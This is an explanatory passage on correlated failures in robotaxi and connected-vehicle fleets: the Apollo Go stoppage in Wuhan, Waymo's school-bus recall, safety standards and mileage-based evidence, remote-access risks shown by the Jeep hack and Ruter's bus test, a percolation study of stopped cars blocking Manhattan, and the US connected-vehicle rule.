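The most likely cause seems to be a failure in Baidu's central service or in the link to it. If so, every car behaved as designed, because they all relied on that service and shared a rule that made them stop in the road when it failed. Without that rule, the same outage might have interrupted bookings but left the cars able to finish their trips or park. China's draft safety standard, which officials completed in June, addresses this by requiring a car that loses communication to handle the situation with its own on-board system.

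Similar failures had happened before. Cars from Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, lost contact with its servers at least four times in the spring and early summer of 2022, and nearly 60 did so in San Francisco on 28 June that year, according to *When Self-Driving Cars Won’t Drive*, citing Wired. Several Apollo Go cars also stalled in Wuhan in July 2024 and caused a traffic jam. After the 2026 stoppage, Jack Stilgoe, a professor at University College London, told the BBC that driverless technology could "still go wrong in completely new ways", The Next Web reported. This kind of failure is new compared with those of human drivers, but the industry had nearly four years' warning of it.

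Gioino (2026), in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*, calls San Francisco's blackout probably the closest parallel to Wuhan. The results were similar, but the triggers seem to have differed. Waymo's cars could contact their remote staff but sent more questions than the staff could answer, while Baidu's cars apparently lost the connection. More staff would have helped in San Francisco but could have done little in Wuhan without a working connection. Cheng (2026), in *System glitch halts Apollo Go robotaxis in Wuhan*, and The Paper's industry source both describe the San Francisco stops as a built-in minimal-risk response, which doesn't match Waymo's account. In both cities, the cars would have caused much less trouble if they could have continued safely without a remote response.

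### Why stopping in lane is a weak fallback

Tech Brew's *The day the robotaxis froze* (2026) points out that robotaxis generally pull over to a safe place when something goes wrong. Nobody has explained why Baidu's cars in Wuhan did not. Stopping in lane makes sense when a car's sensors or steering are unreliable, because changing lanes could be more dangerous. A car that has lost only its connection can still detect the road and steer, so stopping in lane is harder to justify.

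An operator could fairly argue that a disconnected car should end its trip soon, because nobody can supervise it and every extra minute of driving adds to the risk. But that doesn't justify stopping in the fast lane unless the car can't reach a shoulder or exit, and Lu's car did find somewhere to pull over.

The danger to a robotaxi stopped on a fast road is mostly that it will be hit from behind. Suppose a driver is travelling at 80 kilometres per hour, takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. The car covers about 33 metres before the brakes take effect and another 41 metres while braking, so the driver needs about 75 metres to stop. If a lorry ahead hides the robotaxi and swerves out at the last moment, the driver may have only 50 metres and would hit the robotaxi at roughly 62 kilometres per hour. Hazard lights are poor protection in this case because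 following drivers can't see them in time. These figures are illustrative, not measurements from Wuhan.

A stop like this on a slow city street is a nuisance, but the passenger can usually walk to the pavement, whereas on an elevated ring road there may be nowhere to walk to. The passenger must then either stay in a car that may be hit or cross live traffic on foot. The car's instructions may also discourage leaving, as when one passenger's screen displayed a message to stay inside with his seat belt on.

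The length of the stop also matters. If one car blocks a lane for ten minutes, other drivers face ten car-minutes of exposure to the hazard. If 100 cars each stand for an hour, the exposure is 6,000 car-minutes, 600 times as much. A designer who judged the risk of stopping in lane from one short breakdown would therefore badly underestimate the risk of a fleet-wide stoppage. Better fallbacks, such as continuing to the next exit or shoulder, fall under fail-operational design.

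### Why the help lines failed as well

Passengers could call for help in several ways, most of which went through Baidu. One passenger pressed the emergency button repeatedly, and the system hung up each time. He then called the official customer service number more than 20 times before anyone answered, according to Phoenix Tech's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). A college student told Wired that reaching support took 30 minutes.

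One plausible explanation is that the SOS button and the screen phone used the same connection as the rest of the car and failed with it. This would explain why some calls ended immediately. It explains less well why the customer service number was so hard to reach, unless the call centre relied on the same failed systems.

The other explanation is that the agents answering calls were overloaded. As an invented example, if passengers in 60 of the stopped cars called at once and five agents spent four minutes on each call, the last callers would wait 44 minutes. A wait of that order is consistent with the student's half-hour wait, and callers who gave up and redialled would have added to the load.

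Some calls did get through. One passenger, whose car had stopped just after a corner, pressed the SOS button and reached an agent within 10 to 20 seconds. The agent blamed a network fault, offered a refund and let him get out. Lu told Wang Zhen that his car pulled off the main carriageway only after its SOS system responded. The connection therefore can't have been down in every car all evening. It may have failed in only some of the cars, or come back at different times.

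In the car that had stopped after the corner, the screen displayed a message that staff would arrive within five minutes, but ten minutes later nobody had come. Baidu presumably wrote the message for single breakdowns, and passengers who believe it during a mass stoppage may wait in a dangerous place.

The backups that worked did not depend on Baidu's servers. Passengers could open the doors with a button inside the car and had their own phones, and traffic officers could reach the cars, although they had to get through the congestion. If the company's platform was the problem, an SOS button that could also connect directly to the police over a separate mobile connection would have kept working.

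### The suspension and the permit freeze

Apollo Go's customer service confirmed on 1 April that the company had suspended service throughout Wuhan. It had earlier told Wang Zhen that operations had resumed, but later reports indicate that the cars almost certainly stayed off the road. *趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑* (Wang Tiemei, 2026) reports that Baidu also halted the service in several other cities. By late June, Apollo Go was running normally again in Suzhou, Chongqing, Chengdu and Shenzhen, but not in Nanjing or Hefei.

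In April three national agencies, including the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, called in officials from cities with robotaxis or trials and asked local governments to conduct full reviews. China also stopped issuing new permits for highly automated vehicles, according to unnamed people familiar with the matter cited in a Bloomberg report, which The Straits Times carried as *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. The freeze prevented companies from adding robotaxis, starting new tests or expanding to new cities. It was at least the second pause connected with Baidu. Regulators had also frozen approvals for several months from late 2024, after Wuhan residents protested that robotaxis would take taxi drivers' jobs.

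The freeze did not stop fleets that already had permits. Baidu's rivals Pony.ai and WeRide said their Chinese services were running normally. This limited the economic damage, but any rival fleet with the same weakness also kept driving during the review. If the cause had been published, outsiders could have checked whether other companies' cars depended on their links in the same way. Regulators may have told the companies the cause privately.

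According to Bloomberg's unnamed sources, the review finished in late June, and some cities had gradually resumed issuing permits by 23 July. One of the first permits went to Momenta, another Chinese company, for trials in Shenzhen.

### The partial return to Wuhan

In June, Wuhan residents still found rows of Apollo Go cars parked under covers. The app listed the city as open, but anyone who tried to book got a message that no cars were free. From early July, people posted videos showing the cars back on Wuhan's streets, some with safety drivers on board who could take over.

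By 3 August passengers could book rides again, but only in three districts: the Economic Development Zone, Caidian and Hanyang. On 5 September FintecDaily reported that users in the Development Zone were completing trips, while some in Caidian waited a long time without any car accepting their order. The restart avoided the busy city centre and concentrated on simpler suburban roads. That should reduce the harm from another mass stop, whether or not Baidu has fixed the original fault.

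The changes visible to passengers are modest. Wang Tiemei found that Apollo Go cars returning to service in other cities carried a new safety card showing where to find the emergency pull ring and escape hammer. On 18 August, Baidu updated its user terms, which now describe the technology as still in testing and list network failure, lost communication, hacking and power failure as known risks. Passengers accept these risks when they book a ride, but drivers who come up behind a stopped car have not agreed to them.

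## Waymo's school-bus recall and the assessment of robotaxi safety

All American states require drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus, then drove around the front of it while students were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, learned of this from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so similar incidents had very probably happened before.

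Unlike the stoppages in San Francisco and Wuhan, the school-bus passes happened one at a time, over months. But most of the early ones probably came from a defect that every car in the fleet had.

### How one release changed the fleet

Waymo described the defect to the regulator in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The recall covers 3,067 vehicles, and the report lists 100 percent of them as having the defect. The percentage is often much lower in recalls over a mechanical part, because only some of the parts are defective.

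Waymo's cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking priority vehicles, including public and school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025, which Waymo deployed broadly in mid-September, changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that change, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus. When this happened, the car drove off while the bus's stop arm was still out.

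The feature for priority vehicles had been in the cars earlier without causing this problem. The new prediction method was presumably an improvement in other ways. The problem came from combining the two, and engineers can easily miss this kind of defect if they test each change separately.

Waymo's field monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. In October its engineers investigated a rise in school-bus passes and found the cause. On 30 October an internal committee decided to release a fix ahead of the normal schedule, and all affected cars received it between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer ranks getting out of the way above staying stopped for a school bus. The formal recall followed on 10 December. No cars had to go to a garage, because Waymo owns them all and had already updated them.

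Waymo linked 12 citations and no collisions to the defect. Tanya Topka, who heads NHTSA's defects office, wrote to Waymo that a letter from the Austin school district in Texas listed 19 documented passes. Both figures may be right, because Waymo counted only the citations that it attributed to this one behaviour. If so, some passes had another cause. The recall report also hints at another cause. It describes engineers studying "increased rates" of passes, which implies that the cars had sometimes passed buses before the August release.

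### Passes after the repair

Waymo told the Austin school district that software updates were in place as of 5 November. The district replied on 20 November that Waymo cars had illegally passed school buses five more times since then, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. These five incidents are weak evidence that the fix failed, because the rollout continued until 17 November and some of the cars may still have had the old software.

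The later violations are harder to excuse. Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (2026) lists illegal passes on 11, 13 and 19 December and on 12 January, which brought the district's total to 24. In early December the district had lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for tests, and Waymo brought two cars and tested for four hours. The district's transport director said two or three more violations followed.

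A test of that size had little chance of finding a rare failure. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports Waymo's statement that its cars handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week. If the number is 3,000, and the 12 citations, which fell within about seven weeks, were the only failures, the cars failed in about one encounter in 1,750. At that rate, 100 staged encounters would have had a 6 percent chance of producing any failures, and Waymo would have needed more than 5,000 for a 95 percent chance. The true failure rate was probably higher, because illegal passes of buses without cameras may go unrecorded. A good test would also produce failures more often by concentrating on difficult layouts. Even so, an afternoon of testing in a parking lot could only reveal whether a fix was badly broken, and could not confirm that it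 worked.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall's remedy is adequate. It said most of the school-bus passes it had identified took place after 17 November 2025, when Waymo completed the fix. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

NHTSA gave no count, but if its total includes the 19 passes that Austin had documented by 20 November, a majority after the repair means about 20 or more. The cars may well pass buses less often per encounter than they did in October 2025, because the period after the fix is much longer than the two months before it, and people report more incidents once they know to look. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety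 violations* (2026), although the summer holidays account for part of that time. The figures do show that the November update did not end the problem.

### The wrong answer from Michigan

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes one of the later passes, which happened in Austin at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026. The NTSB investigates accidents and recommends changes but doesn't regulate.

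A school bus had stopped on East Oltorf Street with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three cars in the next lane drove past the bus. The Waymo car sent remote assistance a query on whether this was a school bus with active signals. Another car passed. An agent in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still extended. The car behind followed. Of the six vehicles that passed the bus, five had human drivers.

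The recalled defect doesn't explain this pass. The car had stopped correctly and stayed where it was until a remote agent gave it false information. Changing how the software weighs blocking a bus would not have prevented that. The cause lay in the remote assistance service, which all the cars also share. If the agent made an isolated mistake, the case is little evidence about the rest of the fleet. If agents often can't see a bus clearly, or if their training leaves them unsure what counts as an active signal, the same mistake could happen with any car that requests help.

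One remedy would be that, when a car's sensors suggest a stop arm is out, a second agent must agree before the car moves. That would add questions to the queue that overflowed in the San Francisco blackout, but the extra load should be small because school-bus encounters are infrequent.

The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. It is also examining the other Austin incidents, including one on 14 January in which a Waymo vehicle passed a bus on a special-needs route. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports another incident on 25 March.

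### What crashes per mile leave out

Waymo's main defence is its crash record. In a statement to CBS News, reported in *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025), the company claimed five times fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and twelve times fewer involving pedestrians. Waymo gave no mileage in the statement. According to NHTSA's opening notice, the system passed 100 million miles in July 2025. At two million miles a week, it would have reached about 140 million by the time of the statement. If the comparison rests on a similar distance, a fivefold difference is far too large to be due to chance. The exact size of the difference depends on which human drivers and roads Waymo used as the benchmark.

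Waymo makes the same kind of comparison for single events. NHTSA opened another investigation in January 2026 after a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica. In a statement quoted in Education Week (2026), Waymo said that, based on its model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 miles per hour, and it called its car's lower impact speed a safety benefit. That may be correct, but this comparison, like the earlier one, is between one car and one driver.

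A crash rate could not have revealed the school-bus defect, because none of the passes caused a collision. A mass stoppage hardly changes the rate either. If 100 cars that normally average 15 miles per hour stand still for an hour, the fleet loses 1,500 of that week's two million miles, less than a tenth of a percent. A stopped car injures nobody unless someone runs into it, so the number of injury crashes may not change. If the stoppage delays an ambulance and a patient gets worse, crash statistics don't include that harm.

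Even if the stoppage caused five injury crashes, they would add only 0.05 crashes per million miles over a year of about 100 million miles, the same as five crashes spread over five months. To detect a stoppage, a regulator would have to request other data, such as the largest number of cars immobilised at once or the total hours they blocked a lane.

None of this makes the crash comparison wrong, and the chance of injury per mile is the figure that matters for most people on most days.

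### What the engineering standards examine

Besides using crash records, engineers analyse a design before it goes on the road. Three standards shape this analysis for automated cars.

ISO 26262, the car industry's main standard for functional safety, covers hazards caused by malfunctions in electrical or electronic systems. If a design relies on two elements being independent, such as two computers that can each operate the brakes, the engineers must carry out a dependent failure analysis. They look for anything that could make both fail at once, such as a shared power supply or sensor signal, identical software, or heat that reaches both, and for ways a failure in one could spread to the other. They then remove each dependency they find or justify leaving it in.

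This is the same problem as common-cause failure in a fleet, but the standard considers it only within a single vehicle. Its unit of analysis is the "item", a system or group of systems that performs a vehicle-level function. An analyst following the standard would ask whether one bug could disable both braking computers in a car, but would have no reason to ask whether the same bug could affect other cars in the fleet. The analysis would probably have missed the school-bus defect too, because no component had failed and the cars had lost no redundancy.

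That defect fits better under ISO 21448, which covers hazards that occur without any malfunction, because the specification missed a situation or the sensors and algorithms weren't good enough for it. Engineers using this standard search for the conditions that trigger hazardous behaviour. They use analysis, simulation and road tests to try to reduce the number of both known and undiscovered hazardous scenarios.

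A stopped school bus with a car partly in its way is an easy scenario to imagine. If Waymo had tested every new release against it, the company might have caught the August change before deployment. It isn't public whether Waymo's test library contained such a scenario. But ISO 21448 also uses the individual vehicle as its unit of analysis. An analyst would include a dark traffic signal as a condition that one car must handle, but would not naturally consider several hundred cars meeting dark signals on the same evening. The standard does call for companies to keep watching for new hazards after release, and a fleet helps with that because it gathers experience quickly.

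UL 4600 was written for autonomous products, and it comes closest to covering the fleet as a whole. It calls for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a defined use. The standard sets no pass mark but lists subjects the argument has to address, including some beyond the car itself, such as maintenance, software updates and support staff. The company is also meant to track safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show whether the argument's assumptions still hold once the cars are in service.

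The number of passes per thousand school-bus encounters would be a good indicator of this kind. Waymo's field monitoring seems to have worked roughly this way, and it was the only method here that caught the defect. Waymo took more than five weeks from the first known case to decide to send a fix, and its whole fleet stayed on the road in the meantime.

The basic unit of UL 4600 is still the vehicle, together with its support. A company could add a claim that no single event will leave more than, say, 20 cars stopped in traffic at once. It would then need evidence about remote-assistance staffing, servers and fallback rules, which is what San Francisco and Wuhan lacked. But someone has to think of adding the claim, because a careful safety case for one car can be complete on its own terms without covering the other 3,000.

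### How much a clean record proves

If the software and driving conditions stay the same, a thousand identical cars driving a thousand miles each provide as much evidence about safety as one car driving a million miles, because every mile tests the same program. Fleets can therefore build up evidence quickly. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) start from this case, in which every mile carries the same small probability of failure. They then note that a significant update or a move to a different environment changes that probability.

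Zhao and colleagues use a method called conservative Bayesian inference. In ordinary Bayesian reasoning, an assessor starts with a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and updates it with test results. Assessors rarely have grounds for a complete prior, and when failures are very rare, the result depends heavily on which one they choose. The conservative method needs only a partial prior, such as a confidence θ that the failure rate is no worse than some ambitious goal ε. It then considers every distribution consistent with that statement and uses the most pessimistic one.

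For n miles without a failure, the confidence that the failure rate is within a required limit p is then at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

In a hypothetical example, the limit is one fatal crash per 100 million miles and the goal is one per 10 billion. An assessor who starts out 50 percent confident that the cars meet the goal needs about 297 million miles without a fatal crash to be 95 percent confident that they are within the limit. At two million miles a week, that takes nearly three years. An assessor who starts out 90 percent confident, because of strong evidence from design and simulation, needs about 75 million.

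The August release was in broad use for about seven weeks before the fix began to replace it, so the fleet drove some 15 million miles with it. By the same calculation, a clean record over those miles alone would have raised the assessor's confidence from 50 percent to 54 percent. A company that updates its software every couple of months and restarts the count each time will never accumulate enough miles to raise that confidence much.

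Companies quote the total mileage of all their releases, which is reasonable only if each new release is at least as safe as the one before. Zhao and colleagues extend their method to this case by having the assessor state beliefs about the failure rates before and after a change. They also mention that the failure rate might be treated as constant because many automated vehicles have a fairly simple safety subsystem that can, for example, bring the car to a safe stop. If this subsystem stays the same and catches most of the dangerous mistakes, updates to the learning parts may matter less.

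The recall shows how easily both arguments can fail. The August release was worse than its predecessor at one task, and data from the 100 million miles driven before it could not have shown this. A subsystem that stops the car would not have helped much either, because the dangerous act was starting to move again, and the subsystem would have had to recognise a school bus to prevent that.

Failures can also be correlated while the software stays the same. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give the example of a car that makes a string of mistakes after a sudden change in driving conditions. In addition to the failure rate, their model has a second unknown, the probability that a run of the software fails when the previous run has failed. For a given failure rate, if failures come in bursts of 100 on average, bursts begin only a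 hundredth as often as independent failures would. A hundred million miles without a failure are then about as informative as one million would be if failures were independent.

Salako and Zhao find that, as a result, a system with no failures can earn less confidence than it would have with a few. This is probably because a spotless record may only mean that the failures haven't started yet, as with the invented fleet whose cars only ever fail together. A few isolated failures are evidence against that possibility. They also find that testing can be futile if the assessor's initial confidence is too low, because even good results will eventually reduce it. In other cases, assuming independence does no harm.

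The model follows successive runs of a single system. In a fleet, failures would cluster across cars as well as over time, as they might in a blackout. Waymo's cars drove most of their recorded miles while traffic lights were working, so even a very large total gives little evidence of how the fleet would perform when a third of the city loses power.

### One repair for every car

Shared software spreads repairs as well as defects, which is a serious argument for it. The school-bus fix reached all 3,067 cars within 12 days. After the San Antonio flood, Waymo restricted all 3,791 of its vehicles that same day, 20 April 2026, at times and places with a high risk of flooding on faster roads, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

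Nothing comparable exists for human drivers. Austin fitted cameras to all 519 of its school buses in 2024 and began sending citations. School Transportation News reports that illegal passes fell from between 10,000 and 12,000 a year to a little over 7,000. Waymo says its vehicles perform better around school buses than human drivers do. That is plausible, but confirming it would require the rate of illegal passes per school-bus encounter for both groups, and nobody has published those rates.

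An assistant chief of the district's police told Fox 7 Austin that about 98 percent of people cited in the first semester did not receive a second citation, while Waymo had received 24. The comparison isn't fair, because a fleet meets far more school buses than any one driver does. But shared software is supposed to let every car learn from one car's mistake, and by that standard the fleet should have done better than a driver who learns only from his own.

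Restricting where and when cars may drive is easier to get right than new driving software, since it keeps the cars out of situations they can't handle. Waymo used such a restriction for floods, and was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the flood recall in May 2026. The Austin school district asked for something similar: that Waymo stay off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Waymo refused because it believed its software fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

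The district's request would have disrupted service much more than the flood restriction, because it would have removed the cars for eight hours of every school day, including both rush hours. It might even have led to more cars passing school buses if passengers had switched to human drivers who pass buses more often. Still, by 30 October Waymo knew that all its cars had the defect and that the fix would take until mid-November to reach the last of them. A narrower restriction for those two and a half weeks, such as keeping cars off streets with busy bus stops during pick-up times, would have been a sensible precaution.

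Waymo delivered the repair through the same channel as the defect, and such repairs leave the cars as alike as they were before. Waymo took several weeks to spread the August release through the fleet, and the first known pass of a school bus came after most cars had it. A staged release gives little warning of a failure that occurs once in a thousand or more encounters, unless the company looks for that failure specifically. In June 2026 Waymo recalled its software again because cars could enter and drive through freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) lists 3,871 units.

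## Remote access as a way to disable many vehicles

An intruder could use the channel that delivered Waymo's school-bus fix to send commands to the whole fleet just as fast. Makers of ordinary cars and buses now use similar channels for updates and diagnostics, so deliberate misuse could affect far more vehicles than any robotaxi fleet contains.

In 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek remotely interfered with an unmodified Jeep while Wired reporter Andy Greenberg was in it on a highway. They demonstrated the flaw on only one car, but its manufacturer, Fiat Chrysler, then recalled about 1.4 million because they shared the equipment that contained the flaw.

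Miller and Valasek were outsiders who had to find a flaw to gain access. A company that runs the remote-access channel already has access, and any government that can give the company orders has it indirectly. Preventing misuse by outsiders doesn't necessarily prevent misuse by those who already have access, or vice versa.

### The Norwegian bus test

In 2025, Ruter, the public transport operator for Oslo and the surrounding Akershus county, investigated manufacturers' own access to their buses. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* describes a test of a new bus from the Chinese maker Yutong and a three-year-old bus from the Dutch company VDL, held in an isolated environment inside a mountain.

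Ruter found that the cameras had no internet connection, so they could not send pictures out of the bus. The Yutong bus had a mobile connection through a Romanian SIM card, which Yutong used for software updates and diagnostics. This connection gave Yutong access to the control system for the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that Yutong could "in theory" stop the bus or make it unusable. The VDL bus could not receive over-the-air updates.

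In its account, Ruter doesn't describe anyone stopping the bus remotely, in the test or in service, or accuse Yutong of planning to. Some press coverage was less careful, including a report carried by Fortune (2025) that the test "showed the manufacturer could remotely turn them off".

Electrive's *Cybersecurity gaps in Norwegian Yutong buses?* (2025) adds that the systems in the bus were "barely integrated" and not concealed as well as a hidden backdoor would be. This is some evidence against a secret plan, but it does little to settle the risk, because a maker with open and legitimate access to the power supply would not need a hidden route.

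Yutong denied that anyone could control its buses from China. It said that software could not manipulate steering, braking or acceleration, according to electrive's *Yutong rejects remote control claims over electric buses in Norway* (2025). Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations* reports Yutong's further assurances that it sends updates only with the operator's explicit approval, that these updates affect only comfort, interface and diagnostic functions, and that data from European buses stays on servers in Frankfurt.

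Most of Yutong's reply doesn't address Ruter's point. Losing power would immobilise a bus even if nobody could control its steering remotely, and where the data is stored doesn't determine who can send commands. The claim about approval is more relevant, but its value depends on whether the bus itself blocks unapproved updates or Yutong only promises not to send them. The two companies also disagree about whether the update channel can affect the power supply, which a published third-party test could settle.

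Norway has hundreds of Yutong buses, so the same access could in theory affect many of them at once. Ruter's experts also found vulnerabilities in a Chinese update platform that Yutong uses. The platform's provider has since fixed them, but before that an outsider might have been able to reach vehicles from several makers through this one supplier.

The VDL bus has no remote connection, which removes this risk but also rules out quick remote repairs. Ruter chose a compromise. The Yutong bus has only one link between its critical systems and the outside world, so Ruter can cut that link, or delay incoming signals and examine an update before it reaches the bus. Harmful commands in an update are hard to spot, and a delay also holds up urgent security fixes. But even an operator that can't interpret the code could install the update on one bus first and wait to see whether anything goes wrong.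 Ruter wants such controls in place soon because it expects the next generation of buses to be more integrated and harder to isolate.

### How stopped cars cut a city apart

*Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles* (Vivek, Yanni and colleagues, 2019) is the main quantitative study of a mass attack. It examines what would happen to traffic if many cars suddenly stopped at the same time, but not how an intruder might gain access to them.

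The study began with a simulated three-lane road on which some randomly chosen cars stopped and the rest tried to drive round them. Traffic stopped completely in about 85 percent of the runs and moved much more slowly in the others. The outcome depended on the density of stopped cars and hardly at all on how many other cars were on the road.

Vivek and colleagues explain this with percolation, the mathematics of when scattered pieces join into a continuous path. If stopped cars happen to stand nearly side by side in every lane, they form such a path across the road and block all traffic, however light it is. In an ordinary breakdown, by contrast, a queue builds up gradually behind the obstacle.

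The probability of such a barrier follows from geometry. Take a road of length L with m lanes and n stopped cars in each lane. Two stopped cars in neighbouring lanes block both lanes if they are less than s apart, because a third car can't weave between them. The study sets s at 14 metres, twice the space that a car takes up in dense traffic. For two cars at random positions, the probability of this is

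q = (s/L) × (2 − s/L).

Blocking all m lanes takes one car from each lane and m − 1 such close pairs. There are N = nᵐ ways to pick one car per lane, so the probability that at least one combination blocks the road is approximately

P = 1 − (1 − qᵐ⁻¹)ᴺ.

On a two-lane road one kilometre long with six stopped cars in each lane, q is about 0.028 and there are 36 pairs, so the chance of a complete blockage is 64 percent. A third lane with six more stopped cars would lower that to 15 percent. But with 13 stopped cars per lane, the chance is 99 percent for two lanes and 82 percent for three, so extra lanes help much less when many cars have stopped. The formula closely matched the simulations and also matched recorded positions of real drivers' cars.

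### The Manhattan threshold

The second step applied the formula to a street map of Manhattan. For a given density of stopped cars, the model marked each street as open or blocked at random, using the formula's probability for a street of that length and number of lanes. It then measured how many junctions drivers could still reach from one another.

With up to about ten stopped cars per kilometre per lane, only small areas were cut off, and people in nearly every part of the city could still reach hospitals and fire stations. At about 13, the road network broke into separate pieces of similar size. Above 20, almost every road was blocked.

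The critical density of 13 is about 10 percent of the cars that Manhattan's roads can hold, or about 30 percent of the cars on them in moderate traffic. Honda, Toyota, Ford and General Motors, the four largest makers by New York State registrations, each have a share of roughly 10 percent. Vivek and colleagues estimate that if an intruder stopped all of one such maker's cars at rush hour, the probability of city-wide disruption would be over 40 percent. If the intruder stopped two makers' cars, it would be over 95 percent.

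These figures depend on the strong assumptions that every car of the chosen make is connected, that they all stop at once at random positions, and that nobody pushes or tows any of them away. The formula also exaggerates the damage by treating every single-lane street as blocked whenever the density is above zero, even if no car has stopped there.

The study also omits blockages inside junctions, which probably has the opposite effect. Adding a 20-metre junction to a two-lane, 100-metre block at the critical density raises the chance of a blockage by about 5 percentage points. The study justifies the omission with an example in which adding the same junction to a one-kilometre road barely changes the result, but the density in that example is so high that the road is almost certainly blocked already. The threshold of 13 is therefore best read as a rough estimate.

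Current robotaxi fleets are too small to break up a city in this sense. In the model, more than 95 percent of Manhattan's street segments stayed usable with up to about 2,500 stopped cars, roughly twice the size of the San Francisco or Wuhan fleet. But in one run, 2,500 stopped cars blocked over 70 percent of the roads in the neighbourhood just south of Central Park.

The percolation formula covers only the first moments after the cars stop, so it leaves out the queues that then make the disruption worse. *Quantifying Urban Road Network Vulnerability and Resilience to Attacks* (2020), a follow-up study, simulated street grids over time and found that jams spread outwards from the blocked vehicles. The accidental stoppages in San Francisco and Wuhan caused jams of this kind with far fewer stopped cars than the percolation threshold requires.

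### Separate networks as a limit on reach

Vivek and colleagues propose dividing connected vehicles among several networks, so that breaking into one gives no access to the others. If k networks each serve an equal share of the vehicles, one intrusion can stop at most 1/k of them.

In bumper-to-bumper traffic, with one car every 7 metres, each lane holds about 143 cars per kilometre. If all of them depend on one network, an intruder could stop them all. A maker with a 10 percent share accounts for about 14, just over the threshold of 13. If 20 networks serve 5 percent each, one intrusion could stop about seven, roughly half the threshold. The study estimates the chance of city-wide fragmentation in that case at below 10 percent.

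Seven stopped cars per lane would still have about a three in four chance of blocking a two-lane road one kilometre long. The split protects the city as a whole much better than it protects a long bridge or tunnel, where drivers have no side street to turn into. Two simultaneous intrusions would also reach the threshold in the heaviest traffic, though it would take about six in moderate traffic.

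The networks must also be separate in practice. If all 20 run the same update software, an intruder who finds a flaw in it can use that flaw against every network. Sharing passwords, staff or a supplier, such as the platform in the Yutong case, creates the same risk.

A robotaxi company could apply the idea within its own fleet by dividing its cars into groups, each with its own credentials and update server. If it split 1,000 cars into 20 groups, one stolen credential would expose 50 cars. The company would have to send each fix through 20 servers, which is more work but makes it natural to try an update on one group first. A command to stop the whole fleet in an emergency would work across every group, so its designers would need to weigh its usefulness against the shared risk it brings back.

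### The American connected-vehicle rule

The US government has focused on who supplies the technology. On 16 January 2025, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published a final rule, *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2025). It bars technology from companies that China or Russia owns, controls or can direct, including any company under their jurisdiction.

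The rule restricts both hardware and software in passenger vehicles' connectivity systems, which handle mobile, Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and similar external links. In their automated driving systems, it restricts only software. The software restrictions start with model year 2027. The hardware restrictions start with model year 2030, or on 1 January 2029 for parts not tied to a model year. Also from model year 2027, makers under Chinese or Russian control may not sell new connected cars containing these systems without the bureau's authorisation, even if the technology comes from elsewhere.

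In its risk assessment, the bureau argues that Chinese and Russian law lets the authorities compel companies to cooperate with the security services, and that companies supplying a car's connectivity or driving software have privileged access to the car. It concludes that a hostile government could use that access to collect sensitive data or manipulate vehicles remotely. The bureau adds that China has already placed malware in American infrastructure networks, and treats this as evidence of intent.

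One commenter objected that these threats were hypothetical and that Chinese and Russian companies had good reason to avoid provoking a conflict. The bureau conceded that many of the risks are "forward-looking" but replied that a government might decide the strategic benefit outweighed the consequences. Its caution is reasonable, since a lack of past attacks is weak evidence that a rare event affecting many vehicles at once won't happen. But the same reasoning could justify almost any ban, so the strength of the case depends on how much access a supplier actually has.

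The bureau had first considered six systems. After commenters asked for a narrower rule, it kept automated driving, combined telematics with satellite and mobile communications into the connectivity category, and left out operating systems, driver assistance and battery management. Ruter later found that a manufacturer could reach a bus's battery and power controls through a mobile connection. The American rule would bar that kind of connection in a passenger car but doesn't cover buses. The bureau said it intended to propose a separate rule for commercial vehicles.

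### Changes in 2026

The software deadline took effect on 17 March 2026. Jacobs reports in *US bans Chinese software from connected cars, triggering a major industry overhaul* that Chinese-written code could stay in use if a non-Chinese owner acquired it before that date. Eagle Wireless, an Ohio company, acquired code from the Chinese firm Quectel, the world's largest maker of mobile modules. Such a transfer ends the old owner's control over future updates if that owner gives up all access, but outsiders can still find flaws already in the code.

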